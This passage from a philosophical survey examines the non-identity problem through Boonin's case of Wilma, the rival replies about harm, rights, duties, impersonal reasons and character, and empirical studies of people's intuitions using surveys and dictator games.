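Suppose you are dying and your doctor has two medicines. Medicine A will save you but leave you with a much diminished life, and medicine B will restore you to full health. He gives you A. If he hadn't, he would have stormed out and let you die. P2 implies that he has not harmed you, which is hard to believe when he could have given you B.

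Roberts's other example is closer to Wilma's case. Warren is about to have a child by in vitro fertilisation, and his sperm and a donor's egg are in a glass dish. He adds a chemical that he knows will impair the child, perhaps because someone has paid him $100 to do it. If Warren had not added the chemical, he would have thrown the dish's contents away. The child, Percy, has a life clearly worth living, so he is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. But Warren could have left the dish alone, and Percy would have existed without the impairment.

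On Roberts's version of P2, a choice harms a person only if the agent had an option that would have been better for that person. Warren and the doctor can therefore count as doing harm. Wilma still doesn't harm Pebbles, because she had no better option for Pebbles, so Roberts agrees with Boonin about the original case.

Roberts thinks Risky Policy is different. Consider Polly, whom the toxic waste kills at forty. If the society had chosen the safe policy, Polly would not have existed, but it was physically possible, though extremely unlikely, for her to be born anyway and live longer. Roberts replies that before the society chose, Polly was just as unlikely to be born under the risky policy, because so many things had to happen in exactly the right way. If her chances were equally tiny either way, the safe policy gave her the better prospect, since she would live longer if she existed, whereas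 waiting gave Pebbles no such prospect.

Boonin sets aside the question of how many options there are in Risky Policy and discusses the doctor and Warren instead. He doubts that the doctor harms you. A friend who does you a small favour when he could have done you a big one hasn't harmed you if he would otherwise have done nothing. The doctor differs only in having a duty to give you the best treatment, so he wrongs you without harming you. Like the remark about the stolen bag, this reply keeps P2 but gives up P4.

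To anyone who still thinks the doctor harms you, Boonin replies that the doctor makes two decisions. He first decides not to give you B, which makes you worse off and so can count as harming you. He then decides to give you A rather than nothing, which does you no harm. Warren likewise decides to tamper with the dish, and then to add the chemical rather than throw everything away. Whether his first decision harms anyone depends on what he does next, since Percy will never exist if he empties the dish. Boonin compares this to planting a bomb in an abandoned building you own, which may be wrong only if you later lure somebody inside.

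This gives sensible answers, although a doctor who gives A without thinking seems to make only one decision and is no less to blame. It does not settle the disagreement about Risky Policy. The doctor would have given you B if he had not ruled it out, whereas Polly would almost certainly never have existed if the society had not ruled out the safe policy, so P2 still implies that the society did not harm her.

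Roberts has to say that the society could have done better for Polly, even though nobody knew how. She accepts that you do nothing wrong if you call an ambulance for someone on the subway instead of attempting open-heart surgery you don't know how to perform. Her argument about equal chances is more persuasive, because it requires only that the safe policy was the better bet for Polly.

### A right to have one's interests weighed

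Someone can wrong you even if they leave you as well off as they could. For example, a surgeon may do what is best for a patient but violate his rights by operating against his will. Rahul Kumar, another contributor to the symposium, argues that Wilma violates a right in this way, which would make P4 false. As Boonin explains the view, people have a right that others give their vital interests appropriate weight when deciding what to do. The right belongs to "Wilma's child" de dicto, meaning whichever child she has. On this view, Wilma could easily have had a sighted child, so by conceiving at once she gave too little weight to her child's interests.

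Boonin asks what it means to say that Wilma's child de dicto has a right, and considers three answers. It could mean that whichever child she has will have the right, just as any child of an American mother might have a right to a US passport. But that child is Pebbles, and Wilma made things as good for Pebbles as she could. It could mean that the right belongs to the position of being Wilma's child, rather than to whoever fills it. But a position has no feelings, preferences or interests, so it can't have rights. Or it could mean that Pebbles has a right concerning how Wilma treats the position. Boonin finds this ad hoc. Sue, a stranger to Bob, would violate his rights by reading his emails, but not by reading another stranger's.

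Kumar could object that the right he proposes is about how Wilma deliberates, so it is not enough that things turned out as well as possible for Pebbles. But most people would condemn Wilma even if she had thought carefully about Pebbles's interests before conceiving her. A person's complaint about how someone treated a position is also less strange than Boonin suggests. If a careless builder puts up an unsafe house, a tenant born years later can complain that the builder ignored the safety of whoever would live there. Unlike Pebbles, though, the tenant would have been better off if the builder had taken care.

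Corey Katz makes a related objection to attempts to solve the non-identity problem with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that we wrong people by treating them in ways we cannot justify to them. Katz argues that whether we can justify an act to someone depends on the reasons of the actual person who results from it. In Wilma's case, that person is Pebbles, who has a life worth living and could not have had a better one.

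### Would Pebbles waive the right?

Boonin argues that even if Pebbles has the right, Wilma can assume that Pebbles would waive it if she could, or will waive it later, because Pebbles would not exist if Wilma had respected it. Kumar replies that the right concerns Wilma's "future child", so no particular child is in a position to waive it. Boonin answers that if Pebbles can hold a right about how Wilma treats her future child, it is unclear why she can't waive it, and if she can't hold it, Wilma does not violate any right of hers.

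This is a good reply to Kumar, but Kershnar doubts that waivers of this kind work at all. He says the fact that someone would agree to something is only an argument that they should consent, not consent itself. Later consent can waive an apology or compensation, but it can't authorise the act itself. For example, a woman cannot make a past rape permissible by consenting to it afterwards.

Boonin can point to emergency surgery on an unconscious patient, which seems permissible partly because the patient would agree to it. But the surgery may be permissible because it saves the patient's life and nobody can ask him. Pebbles might also be glad to be alive and still refuse to waive any right. So the argument from waiver is weaker than Boonin's objections to the right itself. Kershnar's doubts don't support Kumar's conclusion, however. Kershnar thinks Boonin could have argued more simply that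 Wilma does nothing wrong because she infringes nobody's rights.

### A duty that Wilma makes impossible to fulfil

Robert Noggle's argument, which Boonin discusses in his reply to Wasserman, starts from parents' ordinary duty to protect any actual child of theirs from blindness. It is also wrong to deliberately make oneself unable to meet one's obligations, as a debtor does if he gives away his savings so that he can't repay a loan. By conceiving now, Wilma ensures that she will have a child whom she cannot protect from blindness, so she acts wrongly.

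Wasserman objects that Wilma does not make impossible anything that was possible before, and Boonin agrees. The debtor could once have repaid the loan, but Wilma could never have protected Pebbles from blindness. A defender of Noggle can answer that the duty is more general. If Wilma has a duty not to have a child whom she fails to protect, she could have fulfilled it by taking the pills.

Boonin's next objection is that Betty would then act wrongly too, since she also has a child whom she can't protect. She could fulfil the general duty only by remaining childless. One can reply that remaining childless is a far greater burden than taking pills for two months, and that a duty may give way when it is too burdensome. As with Gardner's account, a defender must then explain why the burden is so great for Betty, who only slightly prefers to have a child.

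Boonin also argues that Pebbles would release Wilma from the duty. Parents may authorise surgery that blinds their child if the child will otherwise die, and he thinks a plausible explanation is that the child would consent, or will consent later. Pebbles exists only because of the choice that left her blind, so he expects her to consent too. But the surgery saves an existing child from death, while Pebbles would have lost nothing if Wilma had waited. The child's need for the operation may justify it without appeal to consent.

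Noggle could avoid the question of consent by saying that Wilma does not owe this duty to Pebbles in particular. Then Pebbles could not release her from it, but the argument would no longer show that Wilma wrongs her child.

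## The view that Wilma acts wrongly without wronging her child

Many people condemn Wilma without first identifying a victim, because they think she should have had a child with a much better life when she could have done so with almost no sacrifice. Philosophers call this an impersonal reason, because it concerns how good an outcome is rather than whom it is good for. If such a reason can make an act wrong, P5 is false.

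### The better outcome

Act-consequentialism holds that we should always do whatever has the best consequences. Risberg explains that on this theory Wilma acts wrongly because having Rocks would have led to more total well-being. It makes no difference that the extra well-being would have gone to someone other than Pebbles.

The theory also easily handles the case of Betty, who can only have a blind child. Her son's life is worth living, so having him adds to total well-being unless it makes other people much worse off. Gardner and Noggle had much more trouble explaining why Betty may have her son if Wilma may not have Pebbles.

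But act-consequentialism gives the wrong answer about Jane, another woman Boonin describes. Jane does not want a child, although having one would increase future well-being. If that gain is larger than the burden on her, the theory implies that she must have the child. This is harder to believe than the claim that Wilma does nothing wrong, so the theory fails the modesty test. It is just as demanding outside procreation, since it implies that we act wrongly if we spend an evening on ourselves when we could do more good with it.

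Crisp thinks that objections of this kind apply only to people who recognise no duty except to produce the most happiness. One can hold that we should do this *other things equal*, and that other principles sometimes outweigh this duty. Jane's interest in deciding whether to become a mother could then outweigh it, but two months of slight inconvenience could not. I think this is the best impersonal reply to Boonin. Boonin can answer with his case of a kidney donor, who seems free to choose a blind recipient over a sighted one, but Crisp could say that the patients' equal claims to the kidney outweigh the duty to do the most good.

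Kershnar offers a different argument. He imagines a woman, Francine, who could stop a cruel but weak teenager from blinding a baby, Gerry, with no more effort than it would take Wilma to use the pills, but it is inconvenient and she does nothing. Gerry's loss of well-being equals the difference in well-being between Pebbles's life and Rocks's. Kershnar thinks we could permissibly make Francine step in, perhaps by hypnotising her, even though this infringes her rights. If Wilma's right to refuse the pills is no stronger than Francine's right not to be made to help, and the loss is the same, we could permissibly make Wilma take them. Kershnar infers that it is wrong for her to refuse.

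However, Gerry ends up worse off than he would otherwise have been, which may be why we can override Francine's rights. Kershnar expects Boonin to reply similarly that we may override rights to prevent harm but not to provide benefits. The argument will therefore persuade only people who already think a loss matters just as much when nobody suffers it.

### Mulgan and the threat of extinction

Tim Mulgan, a rule-consequentialist who also contributed to the 2019 symposium, tries to keep the impersonal explanation while asking less of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), rule-consequentialism selects rules solely by how good their consequences are, and the rules then determine which acts are wrong. Mulgan considers what would happen if whole generations internalised a given code. People cannot internalise a code that is too demanding,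 so the best one normally leaves them free to make many choices that don't maximise well-being. Such a code permits Jane's choice, but it seems to permit Wilma's as well.

Mulgan gets a different result by adding the threat of extinction. In his Starship case, someone could prevent human extinction with little sacrifice but fails to do so. This seems obviously wrong, yet the later generations would never exist, so it is hard to say that anyone has wronged them. The Nihilistic Conclusion is Mulgan's name for the claim that this failure is not wrong. He argues that Boonin cannot avoid this conclusion without conceding that Wilma acts wrongly.

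Rule-consequentialism easily avoids the Nihilistic Conclusion, because a code that permitted people to let humanity die out would have terrible consequences. Mulgan thinks a code designed with extinction in mind would also contain a strong duty to improve future well-being and no presumption of reproductive freedom. Someone who had internalised this code would not feel free to do what Wilma does.

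Mulgan objects to a code that is strict in emergencies and relaxed the rest of the time. He argues that people would find it harder to learn and might fail to notice an emergency until it was too late. He doesn't think the additional freedom is worth that risk to later generations.

Boonin replies that he can condemn the failure in Starship without condemning Wilma. It is wrong not to save something of great value, such as the human species, from destruction when you can do so with little sacrifice. Wilma does not let anything be destroyed. He admits that his judgment about Starship contradicts P5, but a counterexample to P5 solves the non-identity problem only if it also applies to cases like Wilma's.

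This is a fair use of Boonin's robustness test, but he now makes a large concession by accepting that an act can be wrong because something valuable is lost, even if nobody is wronged. If the human species is valuable partly because people have good lives, one might ask why the better life Wilma could have created doesn't matter morally. He could say that we have to preserve valuable things but don't have to create them. For example, it would be wrong to let a great painting burn when you could easily save it, even though nobody is obliged to paint one.

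Boonin also thinks that Mulgan's code would be extremely illiberal. If humanity might die out, almost every decision could affect its survival, including what people consume, what they study and how much leisure they take. If Wilma may not follow her own wishes about conception, the same reasoning implies that people may not follow their own wishes about these things either. In *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan himself asks whether moderate liberal consequentialism can survive in futures where humanity faces imminent extinction.

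Mulgan says Jane does nothing wrong, because the code would oblige a woman to have an unwanted child only in extreme circumstances, and Jane's are not extreme. Boonin asks why Jane's freedom should count if the code contains no presumption of reproductive freedom. And if we can rely on Jane to recognise extreme circumstances, we can rely on Wilma to do so too.

This is convincing against a code that gets its strictness from the threat of extinction. Mulgan might do better with a simple rule that people should accept trivial burdens when this would make the next child's life much better. Most people could learn such a rule, and it would not require Jane to have a child. But he would have to show that general acceptance of this rule would do more good than leaving prospective parents alone.

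### Wilma's character

Kershnar thinks all this misses the main reaction to the case, which is that something is wrong with Wilma. In his view, she might not act wrongly, but her choice shows that she is less virtuous than if she had taken the pills, and perhaps even vicious. According to Kershnar, Boonin replies in his book that we have no reason to think Wilma would make the same choice if it harmed Pebbles, and that there is nothing vicious about harmlessly creating people whose lives are well worth living.

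Kershnar objects that vice doesn't require a willingness to harm anyone. He follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who counts indifference to what is good as a vice, and adds that caring about things in the wrong proportion is also a failing. In one of his examples, Frank goes for a massage instead of helping the victim of a car accident, knowing that the man will lose his legs unless he gets to hospital quickly. Frank may not want the man to suffer, but he cares far too much about his massage.

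Frank's choice has a victim, so Kershnar gives an example without one. God can create a trillion people whose genes prevent them from having lives that are more than barely worth living. Or he can create a trillion different people with much longer lives full of happiness and meaning. If God creates the worse-off people because creating the others would take slightly more effort, he harms nobody and infringes nobody's rights, but he does not seem perfectly virtuous.

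I find this persuasive, although the gap between the two populations is much larger than the gap between Pebbles's life and Rocks's. It is closer to the gap in the version where Wilma has Sandy, whose life is barely worth living. Regardless, Boonin can agree that Wilma is less admirable than a woman who waits and still keep all five premises.

Ben Bramble uses Wilma's character to argue that the act itself is wrong. As Crisp explains the argument, Wilma strikes us as cold because we would expect her to imagine having the disability and then take the pills. Acting coldly makes her colder, and other people may pick up the attitude from her, so she and they will be more likely to treat somebody badly. The argument is compatible with the idea that ethics is person-affecting, since anyone they treat badly will be a victim. It is an objection to P3, which says that Wilma harms nobody other than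 Pebbles. Bramble accepts that a similar act without such effects would not be wrong.

Crisp agrees that this counts against Wilma's act but doubts that it explains why people condemn it. Her doctor might tell her that she is being cold, but might also say that she can have a child with a much better life and should do so. Crisp then imagines a dying person who is the last human left. This survivor can choose, without any sacrifice, whether the future will contain nobody, one very happy person, or a vast number of very happy people over many generations. Many will think the survivor has a strong reason to choose the vast number, even though choosing otherwise would wrong nobody. Bramble cannot explain this reason, because the survivor's character no longer matters to anyone's future.

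Richard Chappell, commenting on Crisp's post, suggests imagining the case without an agent. If natural causes determined which outcome occurred, we would have just as much reason to prefer the better one. This shows that our preference doesn't depend on anyone's coldness, though preferring an outcome is not the same as having a duty to bring it about.

### Insensitivity and blame

Wasserman (2019), in *Chasing the Elusive Wrongdoing Intuition*, considers a more specific fault, Wilma's insensitivity to the hardship of blindness. As Sušnik summarises the reasoning, all Wilma knows about her child before conceiving is that the timing will determine whether the child is blind or sighted. From her point of view, she is choosing between blindness and sight rather than between two particular children, and she chooses on the basis of convenience. Wasserman finds it plausible that this insensitivity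 would give Pebbles grounds for complaint, which would count against P4 rather than P5, but he is unsure whether it makes the act wrong.

Boonin makes three replies. The first is that choosing for convenience need not be insensitive. Suppose you can save only one of two drowning children, who are alike except that the nearer one is blind. You can save the nearer child because it is a bit more convenient, while fully appreciating how blindness affects his life.

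Boonin also replies that a bad motive does not make an act wrong. In his example, a man donates a kidney to his young daughter, who would otherwise die, but only because his wife would be angry if he refused. The daughter can reasonably complain that he didn't care about her, but it was not wrong for him to give her the kidney.

Finally, Boonin changes the story so that Wilma has read his book carefully and conceives at once only because it has convinced her that she will not harm or wrong Pebbles. She is no longer insensitive, but the non-identity argument still applies to her.

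Sušnik defends the charge of insensitivity but agrees with Boonin that it doesn't make the act wrong. He thinks philosophers have misdescribed the intuition about Wilma. In his view, people believe that she *acts badly*. This is a judgment about how she made her decision, and her act could still be permissible.

To support this, Sušnik describes Susan, who sees an incompetent doctor before conceiving. The doctor doesn't tell her that she will have a blind child if she conceives now, or that she could prevent this by taking medication and waiting a couple of months. Susan conceives and has a blind daughter, Kelly. Most people will not think that Susan did anything wrong, although she did the same thing as Wilma as far as the children are concerned. He concludes that we must be reacting to Wilma's reasons.

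I don't think the example shows this. Suppose a pregnant woman's doctor fails to tell her about a pill that would save her unborn child's sight. We would not blame her for not taking it, but if she knew about the pill and refused it because it was inconvenient, most people would say she acted wrongly as well as badly. Ignorance can excuse someone whether or not the same act would be wrong if they knew the facts. So our reaction to Susan does not settle whether Wilma acts wrongly.

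Sušnik's answers to Boonin are stronger. He borrows the philosopher David Benatar's point that we use different standards for deciding whether a life is worth continuing and whether it is worth creating. Blindness is no reason to leave a blind child to drown, but it is a reason not to create a blind child when you could have a sighted one. So convenience may decide which drowning child to save, but it doesn't follow that it may decide which child Wilma conceives. Sušnik accepts the kidney example because he agrees that a permissible act can have a bad motive. He says that the Wilma who has read the book could know her act is permissible and still care too little about the condition in which her child will be born.

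None of these judgments about Wilma's motives refutes Boonin, because the non-identity argument is about her act. They may even help him explain why philosophers who understand the case still condemn her. If these philosophers are condemning her attitude, both their reaction and his conclusion can be correct.

The explanation works only if the objection to Wilma goes away when her motive improves. Wasserman suggests that she would not seem to slight Pebbles if she chose not to wait because she was willing and able to raise a blind child. But someone who agrees with Crisp's doctor would still say that she should have waited, since a child conceived later would have a much better life. Sušnik says that his argument doesn't apply to choices between social policies, so Boonin, who thinks Risky Policy raises the same problem as Wilma's case, would need another explanation of why that choice seems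 wrong.

### What people think about these choices

Philosophers mostly take it for granted that people share the intuition about Wilma. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, surveyed readers of the online magazine *Aeon* in January 2017, and 763 people completed the survey. After explaining the non-identity problem, they asked about Parfit's 14-year-old girl and about a policy of using up natural resources, which would lead to different and worse-off people living in the future. Participants rated three statements about each choice from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), with these average results:

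| Choice | It is wrong | It harms the future people | They could blame those who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl has a child at 14 | 4.05 | 3.95 | 3.74 |
| Society depletes its resources | 2.53 | 2.37 | 2.11 |

Participants were split about the girl but mostly condemned depletion, though neither choice makes the resulting people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Doolabh and colleagues suggest that many people already had firm opinions about the environment but not about teenage pregnancy. The cases also affect existing people differently, since depletion pollutes the air they breathe and early motherhood may harm the girl.

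By the researchers' count, 47% of participants in the girl's case and 81% in the depletion case seemed to think that one can harm people without making them worse off, though these participants may instead have misunderstood the problem. People who had read about the problem before were slightly less likely to say that depletion harms future people or that those people could blame us for it. Boonin would predict roughly this pattern if confusion causes these reactions, but the correlations were tiny, at 0.12 or less.

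Respondents also considered how to protect babies from the Zika virus, which can damage a foetus if the mother catches it while pregnant. Mosquito repellent would protect children who would be born anyway, while contraception would let women delay pregnancy and so have different children. Before the explanation of the non-identity problem, 52% preferred repellent and 37% contraception. Afterwards the average moved slightly further towards repellent, mainly because some supporters of contraception switched to no preference. Of the 135 people who mentioned non-identity when explaining their answers, 116 said it had not influenced them.

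These answers are hard to interpret because many participants gave practical reasons that the survey was designed to exclude. Some thought one programme would work better, although the survey stated that both were equally effective, and others thought the contraception programme would force women to wait. The sample was also unusual, since participants had volunteered through an advertisement in a magazine that covers philosophy, half had a graduate degree, and a fifth had already read about the non-identity problem.

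In 2022, Matthew Kopec and Justin Bruner published an experiment that looked at behaviour instead. They used the dictator game, in which one player receives a dollar and decides how much to give to another. Their version had eleven possible recipients, each matched to a different amount from nothing to a dollar in ten-cent steps. If the dictator gave 20 cents, the person matched to 20 cents received it, and the other ten never learned about the game. A recipient could not complain that the dictator should have given more, because a larger amount would have gone to somebody else.

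Dictators gave an average of 23.4% in the ordinary game and 15.5% in the new one. The share who kept everything rose from 32% to 45%. People were also much less likely to say that giving nothing harmed the recipient. Kopec and Bruner took this to suggest that the non-identity problem could make people less willing to make sacrifices for future generations. But they acknowledged that dictators may have given less because people tend to be less generous when more people are in need.

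In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They had 823 Americans play the ordinary game, Kopec and Bruner's version, and a third game, in random order. The third game also had eleven possible recipients, but chance decided which of them received the money after the dictator had chosen an amount. If people give less only because there are more possible recipients, they should give similar amounts in both games with eleven possible recipients. If they care that their own choice determines who receives the money, they should give less in Kopec and Bruner's version than in the third game.

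Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota found no significant difference in average giving in the first game each person played, which is the comparison closest to the original experiment. Players gave about 2.7 cents more in Kopec and Bruner's version than in the ordinary game. When the researchers compared each person's choices across all three games, people gave 1.4 cents less in that version than in the ordinary game, and 1.1 cents less when chance picked the recipient. The difference between these two drops was not significant either, so the small drop seems to come from the larger number of possible recipients.

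Some of the secondary results are less clear. Among first choices, 38.7% of players split the dollar equally in the ordinary game, compared with 30.6% in Kopec and Bruner's version, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Across all three games, equal splits fell by 6.9 percentage points in that version and by 4.4 when chance picked the recipient. About 67% of people gave the same amount every time, but 12% gave less when their choice determined who received it than when chance did. So a minority may care whether their choice determines the recipient, though some of them may simply have varied their choices.

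Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota interpret their findings as support for Parfit's No-Difference View. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a person who always splits money equally, or always keeps it, may not have thought about who the recipient is. Most participants also agreed that depleting resources harms future generations, and agreement was higher after participants had read a summary of the non-identity problem. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people see harm only because they overlook non-identity. But people's answers about depletion did not correlate with how they played the games, so it is unclear whether the two measure the same attitude.

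None of the three studies asked about Wilma. The 14-year-old girl is the closest case, but people may excuse her because of her age, while Wilma is an adult with a trivial reason for not waiting. The games are further from Wilma's choice, because all the possible recipients already existed. If a dictator gives nothing, the person matched to 80 cents misses out on that money, but Rocks can't miss out on anything because Rocks never exists.
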